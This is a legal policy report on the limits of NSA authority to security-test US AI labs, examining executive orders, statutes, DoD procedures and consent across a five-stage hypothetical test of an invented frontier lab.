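# Legal Limits on NSA Security Testing of US AI Companies

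## What an NSA security test would involve and which laws bear on it

Several bodies of law determine whether the National Security Agency (NSA) may test the defenses of a US artificial intelligence company and whether the company may refuse. Broadly, the NSA may test a company that agrees, but it has no general power to test one that does not. Most of the difficulty arises in less clear cases, such as when a company has signed a government contract with testing terms or another agency has powers that the NSA lacks. Even when a company agrees, its consent does not cover its employees, its customers or the firm that rents it servers.

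The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the current administration also calls the Department of War. According to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page, the agency leads the US government in cryptology, which includes gathering intelligence from foreign signals and protecting US communications and data. It also supports computer network operations, the official term for attacking, exploiting and defending networks. Greer, an NSA lawyer, described the intelligence and protection missions as closely linked in the 2010 article *Square Legal Pegs in Round Cyber Holes*: people who know how foreign states break in know what a defender should fix, and much of that knowledge is classified.

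AI companies are an obvious place to apply it. Their most valuable property is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of Chinese efforts to extract the abilities of US models by distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so it needs no break-in. Theft of the weights would be worse, and a security test matters most for that threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work on breaking encryption, and pointed out that the labs secure and police themselves. *Governance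 Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) had already set out proposals for both compulsory and voluntary government attack tests.

### Three activities that are easy to confuse

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. The evaluator sends the model tasks and reads its answers, and does not need access to the company's network. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the NSA a leading part in this work through a formally voluntary framework. The administration finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In practice, the administration seems able to use the review to block models.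 VandeHei reported that it had rejected or pulled back several.

When the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* listed several things that "access" might mean. The NSA could use a model through the developer's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or use it to test the security of classified networks. None of these uses amounts to testing the company, because the NSA would be working with the model without probing the developer's defenses.

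A security assessment checks how well an organization's networks, premises and staff resist attack. It can range from reading documents to a simulated attack by a red team, a group of testers who imitate a real attacker. AI researchers also use "red team" for people who try to make a model misbehave, so a headline about the NSA red-teaming AI may refer to either activity. For example, VandeHei, a reporter, calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models. That judgment is about evaluating models, and it does not show that the NSA has ever tested a lab's network.

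The clearest official basis for security help is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is separate from Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed it on June 5, giving several officials, including the NSA director, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include joint "AI red-team exercises", help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centers. The memorandum clearly covers data center security, but its phrase about exercises is ambiguous for the reason given above. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also treats reviewing models and securing data centers as separate tasks.

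Intelligence collection is a separate activity from security testing. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which sets the duties and limits of US intelligence agencies, the NSA collects signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. Foreign intelligence means information about foreign governments, organizations and persons, or about international terrorists, which doesn't include how well a California company secures its servers. Counterintelligence is a broader term because it includes activities that protect against espionage, but the NSA's counterintelligence duty under the order is still to collect and report signals intelligence.

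Permission for one of these activities does not cover the others. If a company gives NSA evaluators access to an unreleased model, that permission does not cover using the same login to look for a way into the servers behind it. Similarly, a company that lets NSA testers attack its servers has not agreed to let them keep the customer messages they find and pass them to intelligence analysts.

### The example lab and the five stages of a test

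To illustrate the rules, this report uses an invented company, the example lab, which is incorporated in Delaware and has offices in California. It is a frontier AI developer, meaning that it trains the most capable models. It sells access to them over the internet and keeps its model weights on servers rented from a cloud provider. Because the lab is incorporated in the United States, it counts as a "US person", which gives it extra protection from intelligence agencies.

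A full test of this lab would have five stages, each more intrusive for somebody than simply asking the lab how secure it is:

1. Reviewing documents. The testers read the lab's security policies, network plans, lists of who may open what, and reports of past incidents. These are the lab's own papers, though some will hold personal details of employees, and others may be the cloud provider's confidential material, which the lab has promised not to pass on.
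2. Scanning from outside. The testers check which of the lab's systems answer from the public internet and whether they look out of date. They read nobody's messages. But the machines that answer belong to the cloud provider, and other customers of the provider may share them.
3. Deceiving an employee. A tester pretends to be a colleague or a supplier and tries to get a password or an open door. This stage touches a person who does not know that a test is under way. If the employee replies from a private phone or a private account, it also touches property and communications that were never the lab's.
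4. Entering a server. The testers get inside and see how far they can go. They may now see the lab's files and its employees' messages, as well as whatever customers have typed into the model or uploaded to it. The hardware, and the software that keeps one tenant apart from the next, belong to the provider.
5. Copying a dummy weights file. The lab puts a worthless file of realistic size where the real weights would sit, and the testers try to move it out without anyone noticing. The file is the lab's. The traffic runs over the provider's network, and perhaps over those of other carriers. The testers use a dummy because copying the real weights would create one more copy for a thief to take, this time in government hands.

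Later stages of the test are not always legally harder than earlier ones. If the lab agrees to everything, copying the dummy file may be one of the legally simpler steps, because the lab made the file for that purpose. Deceiving an employee takes far less technical skill than entering a server, but it still raises legal questions that the lab cannot settle alone.

Greer similarly distinguishes between those who run a network and those who use it. According to Greer, the NSA may not monitor a network for security purposes until the owner or service provider has formally asked for help. That request does not cover the users, whose consent to the monitoring of their communications is a separate legal basis. Greer was writing about monitoring traffic, mostly on government networks, rather than simulated attacks on a private company, but the distinction also applies to the example lab. The lab's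 signature covers its own files and accounts. For its customers, it can rely only on what they accepted in its terms of service, and for the provider's equipment, only on what the rental contract allows.

### The layers of law and who can change them

Five kinds of rule, ranked by authority, bear on such a test. The Constitution ranks highest, and the relevant part is chiefly the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. Amending the Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so in practice its meaning changes through court decisions. Statutes rank next, and include the federal laws on wiretapping and computer crime. Congress passes them, and either the president signs them or Congress overrides a veto.

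Executive orders are subordinate to statutes. Under section 2.8, Executive Order 12333 does not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. Within that limit, a president can rewrite an order alone and immediately. President George W. Bush revised this one in 2008. The *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that the revision mainly changed Part 1, which assigns roles, and hardly changed Part 2, which restricts what the agencies may do. A later president could instead change mainly Part 2. Orders on AI have been short-lived. President Biden signed one in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Presidential memoranda such as NSPM-11 are just as easy to replace.

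The fourth, less familiar layer comes from Executive Order 12333, which lets an intelligence agency collect, keep or pass on information about US persons only under procedures that the head of the agency, or of its department, has written and the Attorney General has approved. Disputes between the two on non-legal points go to the National Security Council. The NSA's procedures are in a Defense Department manual that Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter approved, and that replaced most of a 1982 set. The NSA works from its own annotated copy, the Department of Defense's *Annex A to Policy 12-3/Annotated DoDM 5240.01* (2022). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5240.01* (2024) requires intelligence activities to comply with the statutes, the executive orders and the manual, so an official who follows the manual but violates a statute still breaks the law.

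Contracts and other agreements rank lowest. They bind only the parties, who can change them by mutual agreement, and they cannot legalize what a statute forbids outright. For a security test, though, an agreement can permit more than an executive order can, because several of the higher rules contain an exception for consent. Greer gives the example that federal law allows the interception of a communication if one party to it agreed beforehand. The lab can therefore waive some protections that the president cannot remove by order.

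A rule's legal rank also affects what the lab could do about a violation. A company that is unlawfully searched may be able to go to court under the Constitution or a statute, but not under Executive Order 12333 alone, because section 3.7(c) limits the order to the internal management of the executive branch and gives outsiders no enforceable rights. Inspectors general, oversight bodies and the agency's own lawyers oversee compliance with the order.

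### Why the absence of a prohibition is not enough

A federal agency may act only if someone with the power to do so has given it the task, whereas a private security firm may do anything the law does not forbid. In *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate et al* (2022), the Supreme Court repeated an old formula that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress authorizes it by statute. That case concerned campaign loans and a civilian regulator, so it fits the NSA only roughly. Intelligence agencies also take tasks from the president, and President Reagan relied on both the Constitution and statutes when he signed Executive Order 12333. But giving an agency a task does not oblige the example lab to do anything. To make the lab open its servers, a president would ordinarily need a statute authorizing the order.

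Each stage of a test raises two questions, whether anyone has given the NSA this job and whether any rule forbids the way the NSA would do it. The document review shows why the first question matters. No computer-crime law stops NSA staff from reading papers that the lab hands them, yet in 2010 Greer found no express authority for the NSA to give private companies direct operational help with their security. It could help only indirectly, when the Department of Homeland Security or another responsible agency asked. NSPM-11 has since partly filled that gap by directing the NSA to work with willing companies, subject to existing law and available money, but it adds nothing where a company is unwilling.

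To enter a server, the NSA's testers would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the wiretap laws and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, even if the president had clearly assigned them the job. Greer lists all of these among the rules for the agency's security monitoring.

For the example lab, the law places four limits on the NSA and leaves five ways the agency might still take part in a test.

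| | Source of the rule | What it decides for the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Limit: the NSA's missions | Statutes and presidential directives | Whether protecting a private lab is the NSA's job at all |
| Limit: Executive Order 12333 | Executive order and Attorney General-approved procedures | What the NSA may learn and keep about a US company |
| Limit: surveillance and computer-crime laws | Statutes | Whether scanning, entering or copying would be illegal |
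| Limit: the Fourth Amendment | Constitution | Whether a test without consent would be an unreasonable search |
| Route: consent | Agreement with the lab | Which stages the lab can approve, and on whose behalf |
| Route: government contract | Contract terms | Whether the lab accepted testing in return for federal business |
| Route: help to another agency | That agency's powers, with NSA experts assisting | Whether the FBI or a civilian agency can bring the NSA in |
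| Route: an existing statute | Powers that Congress has already granted | Whether any official can order an assessment now |
| Route: a new statute | Congress | What a mandatory assessment would need in order to be lawful |

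## The NSA's two missions and where they stop

The NSA collects signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. Neither job includes checking whether a private AI company can keep its model weights safe. Section 1.7(c) of Executive Order 12333, which divides intelligence work among the agencies, gives the NSA director eight duties. Four concern producing signals intelligence and supplying it to the government and the military. Three others are arranging cover for NSA activities, writing security rules for the director's own organization, and dealing with foreign partners in cryptology. The eighth, acting as National Manager for National Security Systems, is the only one that involves defending other organizations' systems.

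### What signals intelligence covers

The signals intelligence mission lets the NSA gather intelligence on people who might steal from the example lab. If a foreign intelligence service discusses a plan to steal the lab's weights over a network that the NSA monitors abroad, the NSA may collect those messages because they reveal a foreign government's intentions. According to Greer, the agencies that request intelligence from the NSA can ask about cybersecurity, so a request about threats to AI companies would not be unusual. Under section 1.6(e) of the order, the NSA can also help pass a warning to a private company when the law or the president directs it to.

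The NSA could not tell from the messages whether the lab could withstand the attack. It would have to look at the lab itself, whose weaknesses are not foreign intelligence. In Greer's 2010 example, the NSA might see a massive foreign intrusion aimed at US banks as it happened, but could not help the banks directly. Other rules, on information about US persons, also restrict what the agency may learn and keep.

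The best argument for stretching this mission relies on counterintelligence. Section 1.4(b) of the order directs the intelligence community as a whole to "conduct activities to protect against" foreign spying on the United States. In the ordinary sense of those words, a test that finds a security flaw at the lab before a Chinese agency does would protect against spying.

Section 1.7, however, divides the intelligence community's work. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI and the intelligence branches of the armed services and the Coast Guard each have a duty to conduct counterintelligence activities. The NSA has only the narrower duty of reporting signals intelligence. Because five other entries use the broader phrase, the omission looks deliberate. A president could get around the omission, because section 1.4(i) allows for further duties "related to intelligence activities",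 but the lab could still refuse to let the NSA in.

### What the National Manager may do

The order describes the security mission in a single line. It says the NSA director is to act as National Manager "as established in law and policy", so the powers that go with the title come from other documents. The main ones used to be two documents from 1990 and 2022, which much of the commentary on the NSA's powers still cites. On June 12, 2026, President Trump rescinded both and replaced them with a single memorandum, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), also known as NSPM-12. It borrows heavily from the older texts, and comparing it with them makes its limits clearer.

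President George H. W. Bush signed the first, the White House's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), or NSD-42. It made the NSA director responsible for examining the government's national security systems and judging how vulnerable they were to foreign interception. Some people now want a similar test for AI labs, but NSD-42 had two restrictions. The director could not examine another department's facilities unless its head approved, and the directive did not give anyone authority to run security programs for "systems other than national security systems".

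Bush's directive was weak on enforcement. Greer wondered in 2010 whether the National Manager needed clearer authority to enforce decisions, and President Biden provided it in January 2022 through the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022). The NSA director could now issue emergency directives in response to a substantial threat or to intelligence that an adversary meant to attack. The director could also issue binding operational directives for less urgent risks, but had to coordinate them with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence for the systems under each of them. Both kinds of directive went to the head of a government agency, who then had to take "any lawful action" needed to protect the system. They could cover a system that a company ran for the agency, but they were not addressed to the company.

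Trump's memorandum splits these powers, so the NSA director still issues emergency directives but the Committee on National Security Systems now issues binding directives. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. The NSA director holds one of its four seats, and the others go to the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the White House budget office. The White House gave the committee 90 days, until September 10, to decide which of the NSA's existing binding directives to keep as its own.

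The new text also gives the NSA more freedom inside the government. It drops the 1990 requirement for a department head's approval, so the National Manager need only advise the agency's chief information officer before examining a system. It no longer states explicitly that systems other than national security systems lie outside the National Manager's authority. That omission matters little, because the powers in the new text all concern national security systems and section 9 leaves existing law unchanged.

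Section 5(f) is a more promising basis for NSA work in the labs. It lets the National Manager "partner and collaborate" with the private sector, which could include the example lab. But the partnership must help carry out the National Manager's responsibilities, which again concern national security systems, and the lab must agree to it.

### When part of the lab becomes a national security system

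The limit therefore depends on what counts as a national security system. The definition is in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), and Greer quotes it from its earlier place in the code. The definition has two parts, and a system must satisfy both.

Under the first part, an agency must use or operate the system, or a contractor or other organization must do so for the agency. The second part concerns what the system does or holds. A system meets this part if it involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also does so if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, though payroll and similar office systems don't qualify on that ground. A system also meets the second part if the rules for classified information protect it at all times, whatever it does.

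If the example lab wins a contract to run its model for an intelligence agency on servers approved for secret material, that deployment is a national security system. The lab operates it for an agency, it does intelligence work, and classified-information rules protect it at all times. After advising the agency's chief information officer, the NSA may examine the deployment and look for ways to break in. The servers hold a copy of the model's weights, so the examination could cover how well the lab protects that copy.

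If the testers found a serious flaw, the NSA director could issue an emergency directive to the head of the customer agency. The agency might then disconnect the system or insist on repairs under its contract. Either step would quickly affect the lab, even though the NSA had not ordered the lab to do anything.

The lab's other copies of the weights are on systems outside the definition. They are stored on commercial servers that the lab rents for its own business, and the training cluster, the group of linked machines on which it builds its models, also serves that business. Because the definition covers systems rather than information, sending a copy of a file to a classified server doesn't change the legal status of the server it came from. This leaves a gap in protection against theft, because a thief needs only one copy and would probably take it from a system that the NSA has not examined.

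The first part of the definition includes systems "used or operated by an agency or by a contractor of an agency". This is usually read to cover a contractor's systems only when the contractor uses or operates them on the government's behalf. A House Republican summary of the White House's AI order of June 2 describes these systems as ones operated "by or on behalf of the federal government", and NSPM-12 likewise extends emergency directives to systems that another entity uses or operates "on behalf of an agency". One could argue for a wider reading, because the definition, read very literally, could include any computer belonging to a company with a government contract, even one that the company uses purely for itself.

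Even the literal reading would not cover the training cluster without the second part. The cluster makes a product that an intelligence agency later uses, much as a factory makes trucks that an army later drives, and making the product is not the *direct* fulfillment of a mission.

Updates are a harder case. If the lab regularly sends new weights to the classified deployment, somebody who tampers with them at the source could corrupt the classified system without touching it, so the deployment's security depends partly on the training cluster's. New weights would normally pass through a cross-domain solution, a device that controls what moves between networks of different classification. Biden's 2022 memorandum treated these devices as national security systems in their own right, and under NSPM-12 the National Manager sets requirements for them through the committee. The NSA could therefore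 have some authority over the device the weights pass through, but that authority does not extend to the whole commercial network on the other side.

Under some arrangements, the rules would cover more of the lab's systems. If an agency paid for a separate cluster to train a model on its classified data, that cluster would almost certainly be covered. Some unclassified systems could be covered too, because the White House under Biden, and again under Trump, extended these rules to additional Defense Department and intelligence community systems described in 44 U.S.C. 3553(e). These could include an unclassified service that the lab runs for the Pentagon, but not the systems it runs for itself.

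Executive Order 14409 doesn't change this either. It lets the NSA director determine that a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. That determination is about the model's abilities, and the servers that hold the model still belong to the lab.

### How Congress fixed the boundary

This boundary came out of a political fight in the 1980s, after President Reagan gave the NSA a much larger security mission. On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, known as NSDD-145. Its rationale was that foreign governments could break into or eavesdrop on electronic systems, and that pieces of unclassified information might reveal a secret when combined. The directive therefore covered "sensitive, but unclassified" government information as well as classified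 material. It authorized the NSA director to examine government computer and telecommunications systems generally, and to approve the standards for protecting them.

It also directed an interagency committee to identify systems outside the government that held sensitive private information whose loss could harm national security. The example lab's weights would fit that description well. But Reagan gave the government no power to impose protection on the owners of such systems. Officials were to encourage, advise and "where appropriate" assist them. Even the broadest version of the NSA's security mission did not include testing a company without its consent.

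The NSA seems to have badly wanted the directive. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, quotes an internal memo by Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA director, who wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. Brooks wrote that it made the NSA director responsible for the security of all US information systems. That overstates what Reagan's text provides for private systems, but it suggests how some people at the agency understood the directive.

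In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that defined sensitive information so broadly that it was hard to say what was left out. That definition turned suspicion into open opposition. Socolar (1987), of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* that the policy listed economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and other government information, and even personal or commercial information that citizens had given to the government.

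The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that became the act, records the arguments for and against the NSA's role. The defenders had a strong practical case because federal computer security was poor. The General Accounting Office surveyed 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable, with adequate staff training at only two. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who chaired the committee set up under Reagan's directive, and colleagues from the NSA and the Defense Department argued that the agency had the experience to fix this. Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's director, warned that a second, civilian program would duplicate work the NSA was already doing. Latham also answered the charge of military control by noting that cabinet-level civilians oversaw the arrangement.

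Their opponents mostly accepted that the NSA knew more. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that stood to gain the work, admitted the NSA had technical skills his agency was unlikely to acquire. They objected to the NSA being in charge. Representative Dan Glickman, the bill's sponsor, wanted civilians to have the last word on standards. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the NSA tended "to classify everything". Glickman also objected that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a rule a national security directive.

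Jack Simpson, president of the database firm Mead Data Central, feared that restrictions on unclassified information would cripple the industry. Bankers complained that the NSA planned to stop certifying the encryption standard they used to move money. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions about what was sensitive. Socolar acknowledged the Defense Department's expertise but called the degree of military control over civilian information "worrisome".

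These arguments apply only partly to AI labs. Hardly anyone in the hearings was discussing simulated attacks on private companies. The critics feared that the NSA would decide which information people could see, and an agency doesn't need that power to test a lab's security. The point about accountability applies better, since a lab that disagreed with a secret agency's findings might also struggle to find someone to appeal to. The defenders' point about scarce expertise is, if anything, a stronger argument now for using the NSA in some way.

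Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, withdrew the definition in March 1987 after negotiating with the House committees, and Reagan signed the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) the following January. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computer systems. The act excluded classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command and similar work. The NSA became an adviser to NIST, which had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only as far as it found them suitable.

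The act gave neither agency responsibility for purely private systems. NIST could help a company "upon request", but under section 8 nothing in the act authorized any federal agency to control privately owned information. However, the act did not forbid the NSA to help anyone, a point Greer makes about federal agencies outside the national security field. The act is therefore a poor basis for claiming that the NSA may never work with the example lab. The obstacle to a compulsory test is that neither Congress nor the president has given the NSA that job.

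The dispute over civilian systems continued in 1989, when the NSA and NIST signed an agreement that EPIC describes as an attempt to give the NSA power over civilian computer security. Greer describes it more mildly, as letting the NSA assess threats and give technical help when federal agencies, their contractors or other government-sponsored bodies asked. The two accounts differ on the motive, but giving help on request falls far short of compulsion.

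Bush's 1990 directive then replaced Reagan's and limited the National Manager to national security systems. Trump's memorandum keeps that limit. Congress has since rewritten much of the law on federal computer security, but NIST still sets the standards for ordinary federal systems.

A president could, within limits, widen the NSA's security mission again without asking Congress. Trump has already partly done so in NSPM-11, which makes willing AI companies an offer of help similar to Reagan's. Congress would have to change the law before a president could put the NSA in charge of standards for ordinary federal computers. An order to examine an unwilling lab would go further than Reagan did in 1984 and would need a legal basis that the National Manager's role has never provided.

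## Executive Order 12333 and information about American companies

The NSA's missions determine what work it may do, and Part 2 of Executive Order 12333 limits what information it may collect about Americans in that work and how it may collect it. The example lab has these protections as a US person, but under section 3.5(k) of the order it would lose that status if a foreign government directed and controlled it. A foreign state fund could probably buy a minority stake without that effect. Overseas subsidiaries have a weaker claim to the protections, because Defense Department rules treat a subsidiary incorporated abroad as foreign even if an American company owns all of it.

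Those rules are in DoD Manual 5240.01, which provides most of the detail for Part 2 and which the NSA annotates for its own staff. A separate annex, the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), covers only signals intelligence. It replaced a 1988 text and gave the NSA no new powers.

### What the NSA may collect about the lab

Section 2.3 requires Attorney General-approved procedures for information about US persons and lists ten types of information that those procedures must allow. Some, such as satellite images that happen to include Americans, have nothing to do with AI companies. A few appear to help the case for NSA testing of an AI company.

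The manual adds a condition that applies to every item on the list. Before the NSA deliberately collects information about a US person, it must reasonably believe that it needs the information for an intelligence mission already assigned to it. The list does not authorize collection for any other mission.

Almost any useful finding from a test would count as information about a US person. The manual's definition covers anything reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, including an internet address. For example, a finding that the server at a particular address runs outdated software would qualify if the address identifies the lab. Mentioning the lab's model by its product name would not qualify, because the manual exempts brand names, such as the Ford Mustang.

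Section 2.3(b) covers foreign intelligence, expressly including foreign intelligence about corporations. Inside the United States, the FBI normally collects foreign intelligence that the government cannot get in other ways. Other agencies may do so only when they seek significant foreign intelligence, and never to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. The manual defines domestic activities as those in the United States that have no significant connection with a foreign power, organization or person.

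A defender of NSA testing could argue that the lab's security does have such a connection because foreign spies are trying to get past it. This argument is serious but would probably fail. The spies' plans are foreign, but their efforts don't make the lab's password rules foreign. If they did, the restriction would protect only companies that no foreign government wanted to steal from.

The counterintelligence category is narrow. Under the manual, the NSA may collect counterintelligence about a US person who it reasonably believes is spying, committing sabotage or engaging in terrorism for foreigners, or who is in contact with such people. An engineer who sells a lab's model weights to a foreign intelligence service fits this description. If the lab employs that engineer, the NSA could perhaps collect enough to identify the lab and assess its relationship with the spy, but surveying the lab's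 network for weaknesses would go far beyond that.

Section 2.3(d) covers information "needed to protect the safety of any persons or organizations". A stolen model with strong hacking abilities would arguably endanger many people. Under the manual, this ground applies when the threat has a "foreign connection", but that phrase is defined by a US person's contacts with foreigners for purposes harmful to national security. The ground also applies to imminent danger to life and to the safe navigation of ships and aircraft. Extending the clause to a company's trade secrets would be hard to justify, though perhaps not absurd.

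### Consent and communications security investigations

A tester could rely on Section 2.3(a), which allows information "collected with the consent of the person concerned". The manual defines consent as an agreement by a person or organization to let an agency take particular actions that affect them. The lab can therefore consent to the collection of information about itself, but not about its employees or customers.

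Consent can be oral or even implied. *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), the Department of Defense regulation that the manual mostly replaced, gave the example of a person who consents to a briefcase search by entering a building after adequate notice. The current manual also lets the NSA infer consent from a published policy, once the agency's general counsel has found the policy adequate and lawful.

A company's consent still does not satisfy the mission requirement, because checking its defenses is not intelligence work. However, the manual does not apply to the NSA's work as National Manager for National Security Systems, or to other non-intelligence work that the Secretary of Defense or a delegate specifically authorizes. For work in the second category, the NSA must follow the policies that apply to the department's non-intelligence organizations. A voluntary test under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum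 on partnerships with AI companies, would fit most naturally in that category.

Section 3.5(g) of the order defines intelligence activities as everything that intelligence agencies may do under the order. Read literally, that includes the National Manager's work, but the term evidently has a narrower meaning in the manual. A test outside the manual is also outside its limits on keeping and sharing what the testers find, so the lab would want to write its own limits into the agreement.

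The manual lets the NSA hold information for up to five years while it decides whether to keep it permanently, and the NSA's director can approve up to five more. The agency may share properly collected information with any other part of the federal government that it reasonably believes needs it for lawful work, which might include a regulator. It must also report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws that it comes across. If the information it collects is likely to be large in volume or sensitive, such as a store of customers' conversations with a chatbot, the director or a delegate must decide whether to authorize the collection and whether to add safeguards.

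The other clause that might cover a security test is section 2.3(g), on information "arising out of a lawful personnel, physical, or communications security investigation". But this clause only governs what an agency may do with the results of an investigation that some other authority has already made lawful. The manual's definition also depends on prior authority, since it describes a communications security investigation as one that an *authorized* investigative entity conducts as a result of a communications security *incident*.

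A red-team test of the lab would not meet that definition, for three reasons. The NSA's missions give it no authority to investigate the lab, and a planned test is not a response to an incident. Protecting model weights stored on a disk is also mostly a matter for other branches of computer security. The manual defines communications security as protecting information derived from telecommunications and ensuring that messages are genuine, including the encryption and equipment used to do so. The lab's encrypted links between data centers would come closer.

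The manual's physical security category doesn't cover security testing of AI companies either. It mentions vulnerability assessments, but it applies only when the NSA has or supports an authorized physical security mission and the people the agency collects information about are a threat to Defense Department staff, sites, operations or visitors.

Separate rules govern monitoring a network's traffic for security purposes. Greer explained that under those rules, the NSA waits for a formal request from the owner or provider. The manual does allow the NSA to check private facilities through a transmission media vulnerability survey. With written approval from its director or a delegate, the NSA may examine the transmission facilities of phone companies and other private businesses to see whether foreign spies could intercept the communications they carry. It must get consent from the official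 in charge only "when practicable".

The survey is limited, though that last phrase could be the beginning of a power to test without consent. The NSA's copy of the manual defines the survey as picking up radio signals and analyzing them. The surveyors may not acquire the content of private transmissions, which includes the fact that a particular communication took place, and they generally may not record private transmissions. If the lab joined two of its buildings by a microwave link, the NSA might be able to report that someone in a parked van could pick up the signal, but it could not use the survey power to enter the lab's servers.

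The NSA may also sweep a site for hidden listening devices if the Pentagon's intelligence chief has approved it to do this work and the official in charge of the site agrees. The sweep may incidentally pick up the communications of people who have not agreed, as long as asking them is not reasonable and the sweep goes no further than its purpose requires. This is an unusual case in which one official's permission can be enough under the manual. The service would be useful to a lab worried about bugs in its meeting rooms.

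### How the order treats entry into a server

Section 2.4 requires intelligence agencies to use the least intrusive technique feasible inside the United States. Under the manual, the NSA starts with public information and information obtained with consent. If those are not enough, it turns to cooperating sources, then to other lawful techniques that need no warrant or Attorney General approval. It may seek approval for techniques that need a warrant or Attorney General approval only after those steps, and it does so through the Defense Department's general counsel.

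Companies can be cooperating sources. If the NSA had a valid intelligence reason to want information about an AI lab, it could ask the lab's cloud provider, and the lab might never find out. Whether the provider could lawfully answer would depend on federal statutes and on its contract with the lab.

Section 2.4(b) is a more important limit on a simulated attack. It bars the procedures from authorizing any intelligence agency except the FBI to carry out physical searches in the United States without consent. The two exceptions allow military counterintelligence units to search military personnel under certain conditions and the CIA to search non-US persons' belongings that it lawfully holds. Neither applies to the NSA or the example lab. Since the ban limits what the procedures may contain, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense cannot remove it by rewriting the manual.

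The manual defines "physical search" broadly, as any intrusion on a person's property to obtain information or "stored electronic data" if the police would need a warrant to do the same. An NSA tester who enters the lab's server, even over the internet, would very likely be conducting a physical search. In its annotations, the NSA marks the procedure on physical searches as one that does not pertain to the agency, and describes such searches as a technique it is not authorized to use. It treats hidden cameras, opening mail and following people the same way.

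The ban is weak in one respect, because the order doesn't define the searches it prohibits and the wide definition exists only in the manual. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense could try to narrow that definition to exclude remote entry without the president amending the order. Courts might define a search differently, but they would be deciding a constitutional question rather than interpreting the order.

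Under the manual, information is collected when the agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. But the definition excludes material in an outside electronic repository that an employee only views and does not copy, save or use. A tester who opened a customer's conversation on the lab's server and closed it again might have collected nothing. The entry would still be a search, because the definition of a search depends on the intrusion and its purpose.

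These limits arguably do not apply to a security test, because the manual's procedure covers searches "for intelligence purposes" and section 2.4 concerns collection techniques, while a red team looks for vulnerabilities rather than the information they expose. But if the test is not intelligence work, the order's intelligence powers cannot authorize it either. The NSA would need an assignment from another source, and would face the criminal statutes and the Fourth Amendment without any intelligence authority to cite.

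Section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333 lets the Attorney General approve, for intelligence purposes, techniques that would need a warrant in a criminal case, but only after finding probable cause in each case that the technique is directed against a foreign power or its agent. A corrupt employee might qualify as an agent, but a lab does not become one by being a target, so section 2.5 does not generally cover security testing of AI companies. Any approval must also follow the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act where that act applies, and under section 2.8 it cannot excuse a violation of any other statute.

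The NSA also could not get around the search ban by monitoring the lab's traffic. With limited exceptions, the signals intelligence annex bars it from intentionally collecting domestic communications, meaning those whose sender and intended recipients are all in the United States, such as a message between two of the lab's engineers in California. The NSA also may not collect foreign communications to target a particular US person it lacks permission to target. It may target a US person with consent, or for up to 90 days if the Attorney General finds probable cause that the person is an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power. In a few urgent cases, it may also target a US person who is abroad.

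The Department of Defense annex allows the NSA to survey the "signals environment" to find signals that reveal weaknesses in US communications security, but these surveys must be reasonable and short, and cannot replace sustained collection. The annex expressly permits vulnerability assessments only for the signals intelligence system's own networks. It does not govern non-signals work, so it would neither permit nor protect a simulated attack on an AI company.

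### Undercover testers and outside help

A different rule, section 2.9, bears on the stage of the example test that involves deceiving an employee. It bars anyone acting for an intelligence agency from joining or participating in an organization in the United States without disclosing the connection to an appropriate official there, except under approved procedures. The manual counts corporations as organizations and doing an organization's work as participation. The NSA therefore could not secretly place a tester on the lab's staff to see how easily a new hire can reach the weights.

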